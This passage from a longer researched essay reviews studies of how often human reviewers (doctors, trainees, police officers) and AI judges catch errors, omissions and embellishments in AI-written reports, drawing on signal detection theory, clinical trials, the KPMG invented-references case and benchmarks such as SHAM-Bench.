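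After later experiments, Wolfe's group attributed the effect of rarity to a shift in criterion rather than a loss of sensitivity. The mammogram readers' criterion may have shifted too. With the AI tool, they identified fewer of the cancers it had missed, but also raised fewer false alarms on the healthy cases it had marked. Both would happen if they needed more evidence before calling a patient back, although the two results come from different sets of images.

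Reading a report differs from searching a picture, so we can't apply these miss rates to text. But rarity should affect a reviewer's criterion in a similar way. If so, a more accurate model reduces missed embellishments by a smaller proportion than it reduces embellishments overall. Suppose embellishments become ten times rarer, and the share that reviewers miss rises from 16% to 30%, as it did with the tools. The number missed then falls to about a fifth of what it was, not a tenth.

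### What a check costs

Rare errors also make checking expensive. Suppose that 1 sentence in 25 is embellished, that checking a sentence against the source takes two minutes, and that the reviewer never misses an embellishment. Each find then takes 25 × 2 = 50 minutes of work. More generally, if t is the time per sentence, p the share of sentences that are embellished, and r the catch rate, then

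time per find = t / (p × r)

| Embellished sentences | Time per find, all caught | Time per find, half caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 1 in 25 | 50 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |

If checking a sentence against its source takes two minutes, a report of 250 sentences would take more than eight hours to check, and the reviewer might have written it in less time. If 1 sentence in 25 contains an embellishment, the reviewer would find ten at most. Checking may take longer when the source is long, because the reviewer has to search all of it before concluding that it doesn't support the sentence.

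At 50 minutes per find, checking every sentence is justified only if an average missed embellishment does more damage than 50 minutes of the reviewer's time is worth. That is often true of a doctor's note. But the harm usually falls on someone other than the reviewer, such as a family that loses its place on a housing list because a report said their house was empty. A reviewer who skips the check may therefore be making a sensible choice from their own point of view.

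People do seem to weigh the effort of checking in this way. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. On hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers if the AI gave an explanation that was easy to check. On easy mazes, the explanation made little difference, because people could solve the maze almost as quickly without it. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more money for being right. A maze has a definite answer that anyone can verify, so the experiments may understate the problem for text that is open to interpretation.

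Medical studies fit this account. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites evidence that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI helps doctors find cancers and polyps more reliably than it helps them with open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose requires redoing much of the reasoning. No trial has tested this explanation directly.

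How much workers gain from checking AI output depends partly on whether anyone notices the errors. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* warns that double-checking can use up the hours that AI saves. It also describes a March 2026 paper which found that service workers left AI-generated content unchecked mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

### Evidence that doctors keep their own judgement

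Some trials in real clinics suggest that doctors are less easily swayed by AI than laboratory studies imply. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,069 participants and 111 specialists at two Chinese hospitals. In two of the three groups, a chatbot interviewed the patient before the appointment and wrote a report for the specialist, with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. An automatic classifier could not reliably tell these specialists' notes from those of specialists who had no such report, and the notes did not differ significantly in how they recorded symptoms, diagnoses, tests or treatment. If the doctors had simply adopted the chatbot's assessments, the two sets of notes should have differed.

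This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence about what happens when the AI is wrong. The chatbot's diagnosis matched the specialist's in about two thirds of the cases examined, and most of the remaining notes had no diagnosis to compare. Copying can't be detected when the doctor would have reached the AI's conclusion anyway. The researchers also planted no errors. The doctors spent an average of 15 seconds on each report, so some may have avoided its influence mainly because they didn't read it closely.

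AI can also improve results overall even if it misleads doctors in some cases. Sánchez describes a Swedish screening trial of 105,934 women in which readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two people. AI support also reduced the reading work by 44%. Some people trust algorithms too little. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on the topic find that people tend to distrust and override algorithmic advice, even when they know it is more accurate. It also reports that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts.

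### Judging before seeing the AI's text

One way to resist wrong advice is to form an opinion before seeing it. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, 2026), 47 first-year medical students at Yale wrote a note about a conversation with a practice patient, then revised it after seeing an AI scribe's note on the same conversation. Raters who didn't know which version they were reading gave the two versions similar scores in nine of ten categories.

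The exception was the chief complaint, the line that gives the patient's reason for coming. Fully acceptable entries fell from 21 to 16, and unacceptable ones rose from 3 to 7. A good entry states how long the symptoms have lasted, but only 8 of the 47 AI notes included the duration in that line. Some students apparently followed the AI in leaving it out, even though they had already written their own version.

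The study had no group that saw the AI's note first, so something other than the order may have preserved the quality of the other nine categories. Most of the students had also already written good notes, so they had little to gain from the AI's version.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They gave 70 doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its diagnoses with theirs. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who wrote their own first scored 82%, and those who used only conventional resources scored 75%. The difference between the two orders could easily be chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better, by 8.9 percentage points.

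The result doesn't show that judging first is useless against wrong advice. The AI alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it, so deferring to it usually worked, and the researchers did not plant errors. An experiment that varied both the order and the correctness of the advice would settle the question.

When doctors in the trial entered their three diagnoses first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three in 48% of the cases examined, compared with only 3% when the AI went first. The AI's agreement therefore means little if it has already seen the doctor's diagnoses, so a doctor who judges first should withhold them until the AI has answered.

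For a written report, judging first means reading the source and noting what it supports before opening the AI's text. A reviewer who has listed a cot and a sewing machine is more likely to notice that the AI added "nursery" and "workshop". This takes a minute or two for a one-page house record, but for the 300 documents on the TikTok litigation it would mean doing most of the reading that the reporter wanted the AI to do.

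## What human reviewers catch

Studies of automation bias measure how much wrong advice changes a decision. To measure how many errors reviewers find in a text, researchers need to know where the errors are, so they plant some or collect mistakes a model has already made. In two such tests, doctors missed about two thirds of the errors and trainees missed about three quarters, but hardly any of these errors were embellishments.

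### Replies to patients

More than 100 American health systems use AI to help doctors answer patients' online messages. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors check AI-drafted replies in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the physicians could edit any draft before "sending" it.

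Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists four errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. One draft misspelled the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked the warning signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's illness as a stomach bug when the message described textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

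On average, the physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Five noticed the problem with the child.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 13 failed to fix each error, at least four people per draft must have edited the text without fixing the error. Some of them may have noticed it, because Epocrates describes the errors as "insufficiently addressed", which could include a partial correction.

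In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trustworthy, 75% safe and 70% accurate, and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload. Most of these ratings fit the results, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error, but 19 of the 20 physicians had just sent at least one reply with a planted error.

Biro and colleagues suggest that seeing many sound drafts made the physicians less vigilant. That may be part of the explanation, but errors in 22% of drafts are not especially rare. They also mention tiredness, workload and a tendency to read the draft as agreeing with one's own view as possible causes. We can't tell from the simulation which of these factors mattered, or how many physicians would have overlooked the blood clot when writing their own replies.

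### Trainees and exam answers

*Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025) used errors that ChatGPT-4o had made without being told to. The researchers had the model answer and explain 386 questions from a Chinese exam for general practitioners. Senior doctors found 74 wrong answers and another 13 right answers with flawed explanations. The researchers then asked trainee general practitioners at four hospitals to mark a selection of the model's responses as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Half of the selected responses were correct. The trainees worked in groups at each hospital, which was meant to stop them from looking things up.

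The 137 trainees in the analysis had an average accuracy of 55.0%. Someone who accepted every response would have scored 50%. The typical trainee accepted 74% of the wrong responses and so caught only 26%. Trainees also failed to accept 14% of the correct ones. The study reports the 74% as a "false alarm rate" because it treats a correct response as the thing to detect.

Signal detection theory helps distinguish between trusting too much and being unable to tell correct responses from wrong ones. The trainees' average sensitivity (d′) was very low, at 0.39. The last row of the table shows how a reviewer with that sensitivity would perform with a neutral criterion, which is the best choice when half of the responses are wrong.

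| Reviewer | Wrong responses caught | Correct responses not accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Trainees in the study | 26% | 14% | 55% |
| Same sensitivity, neutral criterion | 58% | 42% | 58% |

If the trainees had been more suspicious, they would have caught more than twice as many errors but raised three times as many false alarms, and their accuracy would hardly have changed. They were too trusting, but their main difficulty was telling right responses from wrong ones.

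The trainees did significantly worse on clinical cases than on the rest of the exam. ChatGPT-4o also did worst on these cases, scoring 44.2% once the senior doctors had verified its answers.

The study excluded five questionnaires with "all correct answers". This could mean five perfect scores or five people who ticked "correct" every time, but including them would move the average by less than two points either way. Frequent AI users applied a stricter criterion than other trainees, but there were few of them, so this finding is uncertain.

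The 55% figure is not unusual. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* cites a study by Waldock and colleagues in which medical students identified AI errors with 56% accuracy, even after being trained to evaluate AI output.

A randomised trial with 111 medical students included a group without AI help, which many studies lack (EndoAI, 2026). The students answered 25 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. A third saw no explanation, a third saw correct AI explanations, and a third saw misleading ones of similar length and format. The misleading explanations often started from accurate premises and drew a wrong conclusion, much as a model might infer a nursery when the evidence shows only a cot.

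Correct explanations did not significantly improve the students' answers, but misleading ones made them significantly worse than no explanation, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. The students' confidence also did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. However, the students had not yet started their main clinical training, and those without explanations got only 21% right, about what guessing would give on five-option questions. People who know so little about a question have hardly any basis for rejecting a plausible explanation.

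### Errors of omission

Reviewers also have to notice what a report leaves out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the same group's audit of AI scribes, collects published figures on how often people do this. The physicians in the patient-message test caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. In a study by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians who had the source next to the text caught 50.4% of omissions. Twelve radiologists tested by Shen and colleagues caught an average of 61.8% of the places where a word was missing from a report, with individual rates from 42% to 92%.

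Reviewers catch more errors when the task is easier. A radiologist can often tell from the rest of a sentence that a word is missing, while a doctor answering a parent's message has to think of ketoacidosis before noticing that the draft never mentions it. But the three studies used different people and texts, so the difference between 50.4% and a quarter to a third doesn't measure how much the source helps. Fox and colleagues regard the 50.4% as an optimistic upper limit.

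Reviewers also have to check in opposite directions, looking for each of the source's facts in the report to find omissions and for each of the report's claims in the source to find embellishments. Someone who checks every sentence of the house report against the source would find that nothing supports "nursery", but might never notice that the report leaves out the two chairs. So we can't use the catch rate for omissions to estimate the catch rate for embellishments.

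Fox and colleagues cite results for two physicians on MEDEC, a collection of medical texts that each contain either no error or one error that replaces one piece of clinical information with another. Without a source to consult, one physician correctly judged whether a text contained an error 81% of the time, and the other 69%. Both figures are higher than the trainees', but they aren't catch rates because they include correct verdicts on texts without errors. A physician could also be right that a text had an error while suspecting the wrong sentence.

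### What editing shows

Tests with known errors are artificial, so it helps to know what doctors do with real drafts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians who had volunteered used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes.

The scribe's maker supplied editing data for 960 of the notes. Physicians left 143 of them (14.9%) unedited, and the median note had 9.0% of its words changed. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another.

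The 143 unedited notes may have been good enough to leave alone, so the lack of edits doesn't show that nobody read them. The physicians rated 356 drafts for quality and reported no concerns about 68% of them. If those drafts were typical, a physician who read everything carefully would have had nothing to correct in about two thirds of the notes. Physicians changed far more notes than that would require, so much of their editing must have been for style or completeness.

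Editing doesn't prove careful reading either, as the patient-message test showed. The measure of editing counts every added, deleted or substituted word equally. Deleting "young" from a 100-word house report removes an embellishment but registers as a change of about 1%. A doctor who adds a long paragraph about follow-up appointments without reading the rest will seem much more diligent.

A doctor may also read an unsupported claim and see nothing wrong with it. Fox and colleagues had AI models compare 98 notes written by clinicians with transcripts of the consultations, and the models found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In one note, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. Doctors who turn guesses into diagnoses in their own notes are unlikely to object when an AI scribe does the same.

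Physicians in the pilot did notice some additions. In their quality ratings, they reported invented material in 41 of the 356 drafts (11.5%), such as a history of osteoporosis without supporting evidence, or advice on substance abuse that the doctor had not given. But the physicians were the only judges of their own drafts, so the pilot doesn't show how many additions they missed. Taylor also doesn't report whether the drafts with errors were the ones that physicians edited most.

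In another study cited by Fox and colleagues, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The difference gives a rough idea of how much a second reviewer might add, but it could include false alarms as well as errors that the clinicians missed.

### A report with invented references

Invented references should be among the easiest errors to catch, because anyone can search for a title. In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published a report with 45 references on how organisations use AI agents. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that only five accurately pointed to real sources. Another 28 resembled a real source but had a paraphrased title or other false details, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero sells software that checks references, so it benefits from such findings, but it published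 its verdict on every reference.

The report also appears to contain embellishments. It said the Austrian electricity company Verbund uses AI agents to manage smart appliances and the charging of electric cars. The closest match for the reference is a press release about Verbund's investment in a Swedish start-up, which doesn't mention AI agents, appliances or electric cars. The "agents" in the source for a claim about the Dutch telecoms company KPN are people.

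GPTZero compared 33 of the claims with the sources it thought the references were meant to cite. The sources fully supported 12 claims, partly supported 7 and did not support 14. Whether the reference was accurate made little difference. Only one of the five accurate references fully supported its claim, and 11 of the 12 fully supported claims had a faulty reference. A reviewer who only searched for the titles would have found that the report had serious problems, but not which claims to remove.

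KPMG withdrew the report after UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the *Financial Times* that its descriptions of their AI were wrong, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. GPTZero attributes the errors to an AI research tool, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) describes the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

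Other reviewers have let similar errors through. EY Canada recalled a report in May 2026 after one investigation found that up to 60% of its references were hallucinated. AB magazine notes that the report's summary valued all the world's loyalty points at more than $200 billion, with 30% to 50% of them unused, while later pages valued the unused points alone at more than $200 billion. A careful reader could have caught this contradiction without opening any sources. Fortune (2026) reports that GPTZero also found invented citations in papers that had passed peer review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

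These cases show that easily checked errors can survive professional review, but they don't show how often reviewers catch such errors. Errors that reviewers remove never reach the public, and GPTZero searched specifically for reports with bad references. It is also unclear whether anyone at KPMG was responsible for checking the references. Peer reviewers may concentrate on a paper's argument and assume that its references are real.

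### Flying squirrels in police reports

Axon, which makes police body cameras, has built a test of reviewers into Draft One, its software that turns a camera's audio into a draft police report. According to Axon's product card, the officer must review the draft, fill in its blanks and sign off on its accuracy before submitting it.

Axon says it instructs the model to write "[insert]" wherever a report needs a detail the model doesn't have, such as a suspect's height. These blanks are one safeguard, because the officer has to read at least part of the report to fill them in. But when the model embellishes, it supplies a detail instead of leaving a blank, so nothing directs the officer to it.

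The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties group, describes the other safeguard, a setting that inserts silly sentences into drafts at random, such as one about a flying squirrel entering the scene. An officer who reads the draft should notice such a sentence and delete it. Police departments choose whether to use the setting, and Axon's chief executive conceded that the company was "generally getting not-great feedback" on it.

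An officer who leaves a flying squirrel in the draft report of a traffic stop has probably not read that part. Removing it shows only that the officer read the sentence, because a flying squirrel at a traffic stop is absurd whatever the recording contains, and the officer can reject it without checking anything. A statement that the driver "appeared nervous" would fit most traffic stops, so to check it the officer would have to remember this driver or watch the video again.

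The difference can be put in numbers. The reviewer in the earlier signal detection example who caught only 15% of embellishments marked a sentence only if it seemed more suspicious than 99.7% of sound sentences. For any kind of error, that reviewer's catch rate is

H = Φ(d′ + z(F))

where F is the false-alarm rate (0.3%) and Φ reverses z, turning a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. The embellishments had a d′ of 1.68, which gives 15%. Suppose that a flying squirrel stands out much more, with a d′ of 5. The same reviewer, no more suspicious than before, would then catch 99% of the squirrels. A police department could have a nearly perfect record on the test while most embellishments went into its files.

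People seem to rely on absurdity as a clue. When Shoufan and Esmaeil asked engineering students how they spot false AI output, slightly over half of the useful comments described judging by impression. Nearly half of those were about answers that seemed illogical, inconsistent or unexpected. One student watched for "when it talks nonsense". A well-chosen embellishment would show none of these signs.

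Draft One makes it hard to study how often officers correct real errors. The digital rights group EFF found that the product keeps no record of which parts of a report the AI wrote and which the officer added. According to Westword (2025), the AI draft is permanently deleted once the officer has pasted the final report into the department's system. Outsiders therefore can't calculate even the crude editing rates that the hospital pilot had. An Axon spokesperson told Westword that the company had calibrated the model to remove creativity and embellishments, a claim that is hard to check for the same reason.

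### How conditions affect the catch rate

The tests differ in what reviewers could consult and what they knew. The table also includes the share of wrong answers that people rejected in Wen and colleagues' experiment, before and after the model was trained on human ratings.

| Reviewers | What they could consult | Instruction | Wrong items caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practising physicians (Biro and colleagues) | The patient's message | Review and edit the draft | About 33% |
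| Trainee general practitioners | The exam question | Judge whether each response is correct | 26% |
| Teachers, writers, editors and others, before the training (Wen and colleagues) | The full passage, for three minutes | Decide which answer is correct | 53% to 59% |
| The same, after the training | The full passage, for three minutes | Decide which answer is correct | 30% to 35% |

Reviewers can miss many errors even when they have the source. The parent's message contained the signs of ketoacidosis, but 15 of 20 physicians still let the reply about a stomach bug through. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people had the passage both times but caught far fewer wrong answers after the model's training.

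Expertise helps reviewers more when the error is in their field. *Integrating AI into clinical education* cites a study in which most general practitioners failed to reject a wrong AI diagnosis of a skin lesion, but those with some knowledge of dermatology did better. The advanced radiology trainees who resisted wrong risk estimates fit the same pattern. Experts may still miss embellishments, though, because they can fill in the missing inference without noticing, as a doctor might when a note lists a suspected ulcer as diagnosed.

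A general warning seems to do little. The trainees had to consider whether each response was wrong, which is a stronger prompt than any disclaimer, and they still accepted about three quarters of the wrong ones. The effect of time pressure is harder to assess because none of these studies compared rushed reviewers with unhurried ones. In the trainee study, people who answered faster applied stricter criteria, but they may have answered faster because they felt sure.

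### From medical errors to embellishments

None of the planted errors in the patient-message test was a pure embellishment. A misspelled drug name, outdated vaccine advice and a missed emergency are medical errors regardless of what the patient wrote. The trainees' task was similar, since a wrong exam answer also conflicts with medical knowledge. An embellishment may not contradict anything the reviewer knows, which could make it harder to catch.

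The misleading explanations in the student trial most resemble embellishments, because they built on accurate premises. However, the students were choosing answers to exam questions and had no report to check against a source.

But embellishments may be easier to catch, because checking them against the source often takes less expertise than recognising a medical error. A doctor who signs a note about their own patient should also remember whether there was a physical examination.

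The results therefore show only that a person's approval is weak evidence that an AI-written text is free of errors, even if the person is qualified and has relevant material on the screen. They don't show that two thirds of embellishments get past reviewers. To estimate that share, researchers would have to take faithful reports, add invented details such as an occupant or a purpose, and give only some reviewers the source. They would also have to count how many sound sentences the reviewers marked, since a reviewer could catch every embellishment by marking every sentence.

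## What AI reviewers catch

Researchers have come closer to such a test with AI reviewers than with people, because a model can check thousands of texts cheaply. In three of the studies below, a leading AI reviewer found 67% to 75% of the known errors. In two of them, the reviewer often missed additions that were true or that stretched the source only slightly.

### Checking one claim at a time

An automatic check usually has four steps:

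1. Split the report into claims.
2. For each claim, find the most relevant passage in the source.
3. Decide whether that passage supports the claim.
4. Combine the verdicts into a score, such as the share of claims supported, or into a list of claims to correct.

FActScore (2023) applied these steps to model-written biographies and looked up each fact in Wikipedia. SAFE (2024) used Google searches instead. Both therefore tested factuality rather than faithfulness.

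In the sentence about the 1930s terrace, a young family uses the back room as a nursery and workshop. Step 1 should produce six claims. Step 2 matches the nursery to the cot, the workshop to the sewing machine, and the family to the cot and two chairs, but finds nothing for the family's age. In step 3, a strict checker accepts only that the house has a back room, so the sentence scores one out of six, or 17%.

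A checker can miss an embellishment if it splits the sentence too coarsely at step 1. Suppose one of the resulting claims is "the back room, which has a cot and a sewing machine, is a nursery and workshop". Most of that is in the record, so a checker that has to give a single verdict may pass all of it. If it rejects the claim, the verdict doesn't show which part was wrong. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The police ordered Amazon to cease operations", where a label of "unsupported" doesn't show whether the problem is the police, the company or the order.

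Step 3 fails when the checker treats a plausible claim as a supported one, such as accepting the nursery because the record includes a cot. That checker would pass at least five of the six claims, raising the score from 17% to at least 83%. The audit of medical notes showed that the wording of the instruction can produce a change that large.

### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers usually score a checker on two measures. Precision is the share of the marked items that are real errors. Recall, or the catch rate, is the share of the real errors that the checker marks. F1 combines them:

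F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The table shows F1 for the house sentence, which has five unsupported claims, and for the hypothetical set of 1,000 sentences with 40 embellishments.

| What the checker marks | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House: only "young" | 100% | 20% | 0.33 |
| House: "young", "workshop" and, wrongly, the back room | 67% | 40% | 0.50 |
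| House: all six claims | 83% | 100% | 0.91 |
| 1,000 sentences: all of them | 4% | 100% | 0.08 |

A checker that marks everything as an error gets a very high F1 score on the house sentence and a very low one on the longer text, although in neither case does it distinguish errors from correct text. An F1 score therefore means little unless the reader knows how common errors are in the test.

### Additions that happen to be true

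Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested four large models from 2024 on 1,265 short summaries. They gave each model the source and asked it to list everything in the summary that the source contradicted or did not support. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.67. The models' average F1 was 0.60 when they reasoned freely before answering, and 0.55 when they followed a procedure based on FActScore and checked one small fact at a time. Splitting a text into claims makes the check easier to follow, but it didn't make these models more accurate.

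The researchers then sorted 150 missed errors from each model. For all four models, the most common kind was a detail that was true but absent from the source. For example, one source said that a Japanese spacecraft had landed on an asteroid, and the summary correctly named the asteroid as Ryugu.

To test whether the models missed such details because the details matched their background knowledge, the researchers replaced them with similar but false ones, such as a different British city for London. GPT-4o caught 88.1% of the false versions. It would probably have caught some of the true details too on a second attempt at the original summaries, so the replacement may not explain the whole gain. Still, the result suggests that a model's knowledge of the world can make it a worse judge of what a source contains. The knowledge that cots usually stand in nurseries could have a similar effect,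 even though a model has no background knowledge of a nursery in a particular house.

The same study found that an AI reviewer can help catch errors that people miss. It used an older collection in which human annotators had marked 500 of the sampled summaries as free of errors. When a model suggested errors and the researchers checked them, they found that 128 of the 500 contained at least one real error. Across the whole collection, this raised the number of recorded errors by 31%.

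A judge's beliefs may also distort its verdicts when the source is false. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had nine models write texts from data, some of it deliberately counterfactual, and had two AI judges score how faithful the texts were. Kimi K3 scored the texts based on counterfactual data 0.049 points lower than the other texts, while DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview scored them 0.177 points lower. At least one judge must therefore have misjudged the effect. DeepSeek's scores were within a point of the human annotators' 80.9% of the time, so checking overall agreement would not have exposed the problem.

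### A test across six kinds of text

SHAM-Bench, by Huang and Lane, is a broader test. It combines 6,461 texts in which people have marked the unsupported or false words. The texts are summaries, translations, biographies, descriptions of data records, and answers to questions with and without a given text. Huang and Lane ran seven detection methods on it. A Llama 2 model trained on RAGTruth, a large set of marked examples, had the best overall F1 for finding the exact words, at 0.518. GPT-5-mini, a small general model given only an instruction and no special training, came second with 0.498.

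| Kind of text | Model trained on RAGTruth | GPT-5-mini with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Answers based on a given text | 0.865 | 0.603 |
| Descriptions of data records | 0.654 | 0.528 |
| Summaries | 0.469 | 0.495 |
| Translations | 0.398 | 0.435 |
| Answers without a given text | 0.367 | 0.402 |
| Biographies | 0.354 | 0.525 |

The trained model leads because of the first two rows, where all the test texts also come from RAGTruth. GPT-5-mini did better on everything else. A buyer should expect a detector to score lower on house reports than on the developer's own kind of text. Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5-mini's F1 from 0.425 to 0.498.

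An F1 near 0.5 is better than it sounds, because the score drops when the method marks a few words too many or too few. If any overlap counts as a find, GPT-5-mini found 7,542 of the 10,066 passages that people had marked, or 74.9%. That measure is generous, since GPT-5-mini marked an average of 23 extra words when it marked too much, and an editor would sometimes have to work out which part of a long sentence was at fault.

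Huang and Lane had another model, GPT-5.4, sort the 2,524 missed passages. It classified 64% as labelling errors, meaning that the human annotators had been wrong to mark them. Another 14% were overgeneralisations and 11% were unsupported details, such as an invented purpose or cause. The rest were mostly misattributions and subjective wording.

The 64% needs caution because the definition of a labelling error included cases where the marked words were a "modest inference". If an annotator marked "nursery" and GPT-5.4 found the inference reasonable, the miss would count as the annotator's mistake. Nobody checked GPT-5.4's verdicts by hand, so the share of real errors that GPT-5-mini found could be anywhere from 75%, if GPT-5.4 was wrong every time, to about 89%, if it was right every time. In the second case, about 1,615 of the marked passages were not errors.

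The human labels certainly contain some mistakes. One of the collections in SHAM-Bench comes from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), whose annotators were mostly specialists in hallucination detection. When they worked independently, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance, and it rose only after they discussed their differences. *FaithBench* included a separate label, "benign", for additions that a reader would accept or welcome, but the annotators often disagreed about when to use it.

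### Errors planted in research papers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had eleven AI systems review them. The models found a first set of errors too easily, so Litvak made the next set harder, partly by deleting important sentences. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught the most errors, 71, for about 30 cents a paper. Reviewer3, a commercial reviewing tool, caught the fewest, 30. Together the systems caught 93. Litvak cites a similar study across eight subject areas in which the best system caught 71.6% of the planted errors.

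Litvak did not measure false alarms. The review that caught 71 errors made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper. Some of the other comments may describe real faults in the original papers, and others may be wrong. GPT-5.5 without extra reasoning made more comments (704) but caught fewer errors (66). An AI judge decided which comments matched a planted error, and Litvak only spot-checked its decisions.

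All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, and no system flagged its absence. Fox and colleagues found the same weakness in AI judges of medical notes. They made pairs of notes that differed by one error and counted how often a judge scored the faulty note lower, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Eight versions of the judge scored it lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

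That is encouraging for catching embellishments, since an added statement gives the judge something to look up. But the test is easier than real reviewing, where the judge has no clean copy of the note for comparison. Fox and colleagues improved the detection of omissions by having a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. Their best version flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the clean ones.

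Alharbi (2026) reports a much less favourable result in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, an August 2026 audit of AI manuscript review. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference. The evidence against each error remained elsewhere in the paper, so a careful reader could have found the error. Two older models with public weights, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, caught 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when a short instruction to check numbers and figures against each other was added.

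Some of the planted errors were overstated claims, the kind closest to embellishment, as when Alharbi changed "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods". In ordinary reviews based on the text alone, Pixtral-Large caught 67% of the invalid statistics. It did next best on contradictory numbers, at 36%, so it caught at most 36% of the overstated claims. When the figures were included, it caught at most 20% of them. Neither model caught any case in which Alharbi had reversed the direction of a trend.

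The models also gave almost every paper a good score. Human reviewers gave clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and clearly accepted ones 6.8. When given only the text, the two models gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. Giving them the figures as well raised the scores and lowered the catch rate.

The difference between 12% and 71% comes partly from the models, since GPT-5.5 is far stronger than the two that Alharbi tested. The errors and the scoring also differed. In Alharbi's study, Pixtral-Large proposed the errors, reviewed the papers and judged which reviews had found the errors. Its judgements matched human judgements in 92% of the 63 cases checked, so the judging was probably sound, but Pixtral-Large may have had an advantage in finding errors that it had proposed.

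### Why a second AI opinion adds less than expected

If one reviewer misses an embellishment, another might catch it. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. For a panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

As the correlation between ten judges' errors rises from ρ = 0 (unrelated) to ρ = 1 (the judges always err together), the panel's value falls from that of ten independent judges to that of one.

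Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to a task similar to checking a report. Nine models from seven developers read a short text and a statement, then decided whether the text supported the statement, contradicted it or did neither, as with an embellishment. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models, but on a task less like source-checking: choosing the better of two answers.

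| Judges | Task | Average correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models (Kohli) | Does the text support the statement? | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | Which answer is better? | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | Which answer is better? | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three strongest models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, even though they came from different companies. Adding small models to a panel of strong ones made the errors more varied, but on one of the two test sets, a majority vote was still most accurate with the three strong models alone.

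AI judges can be wrong even when they all agree. Kohli's nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were right on 90.9% of those. Nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. However, Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the "wrong" answers were defensible. About half of the mistakes that all nine judges shared came from seeing a contradiction where there was none, which is a different fault from accepting a plausible addition. The study therefore shows that AI judges share blind spots, but not that accepting plausible additions is the main one.

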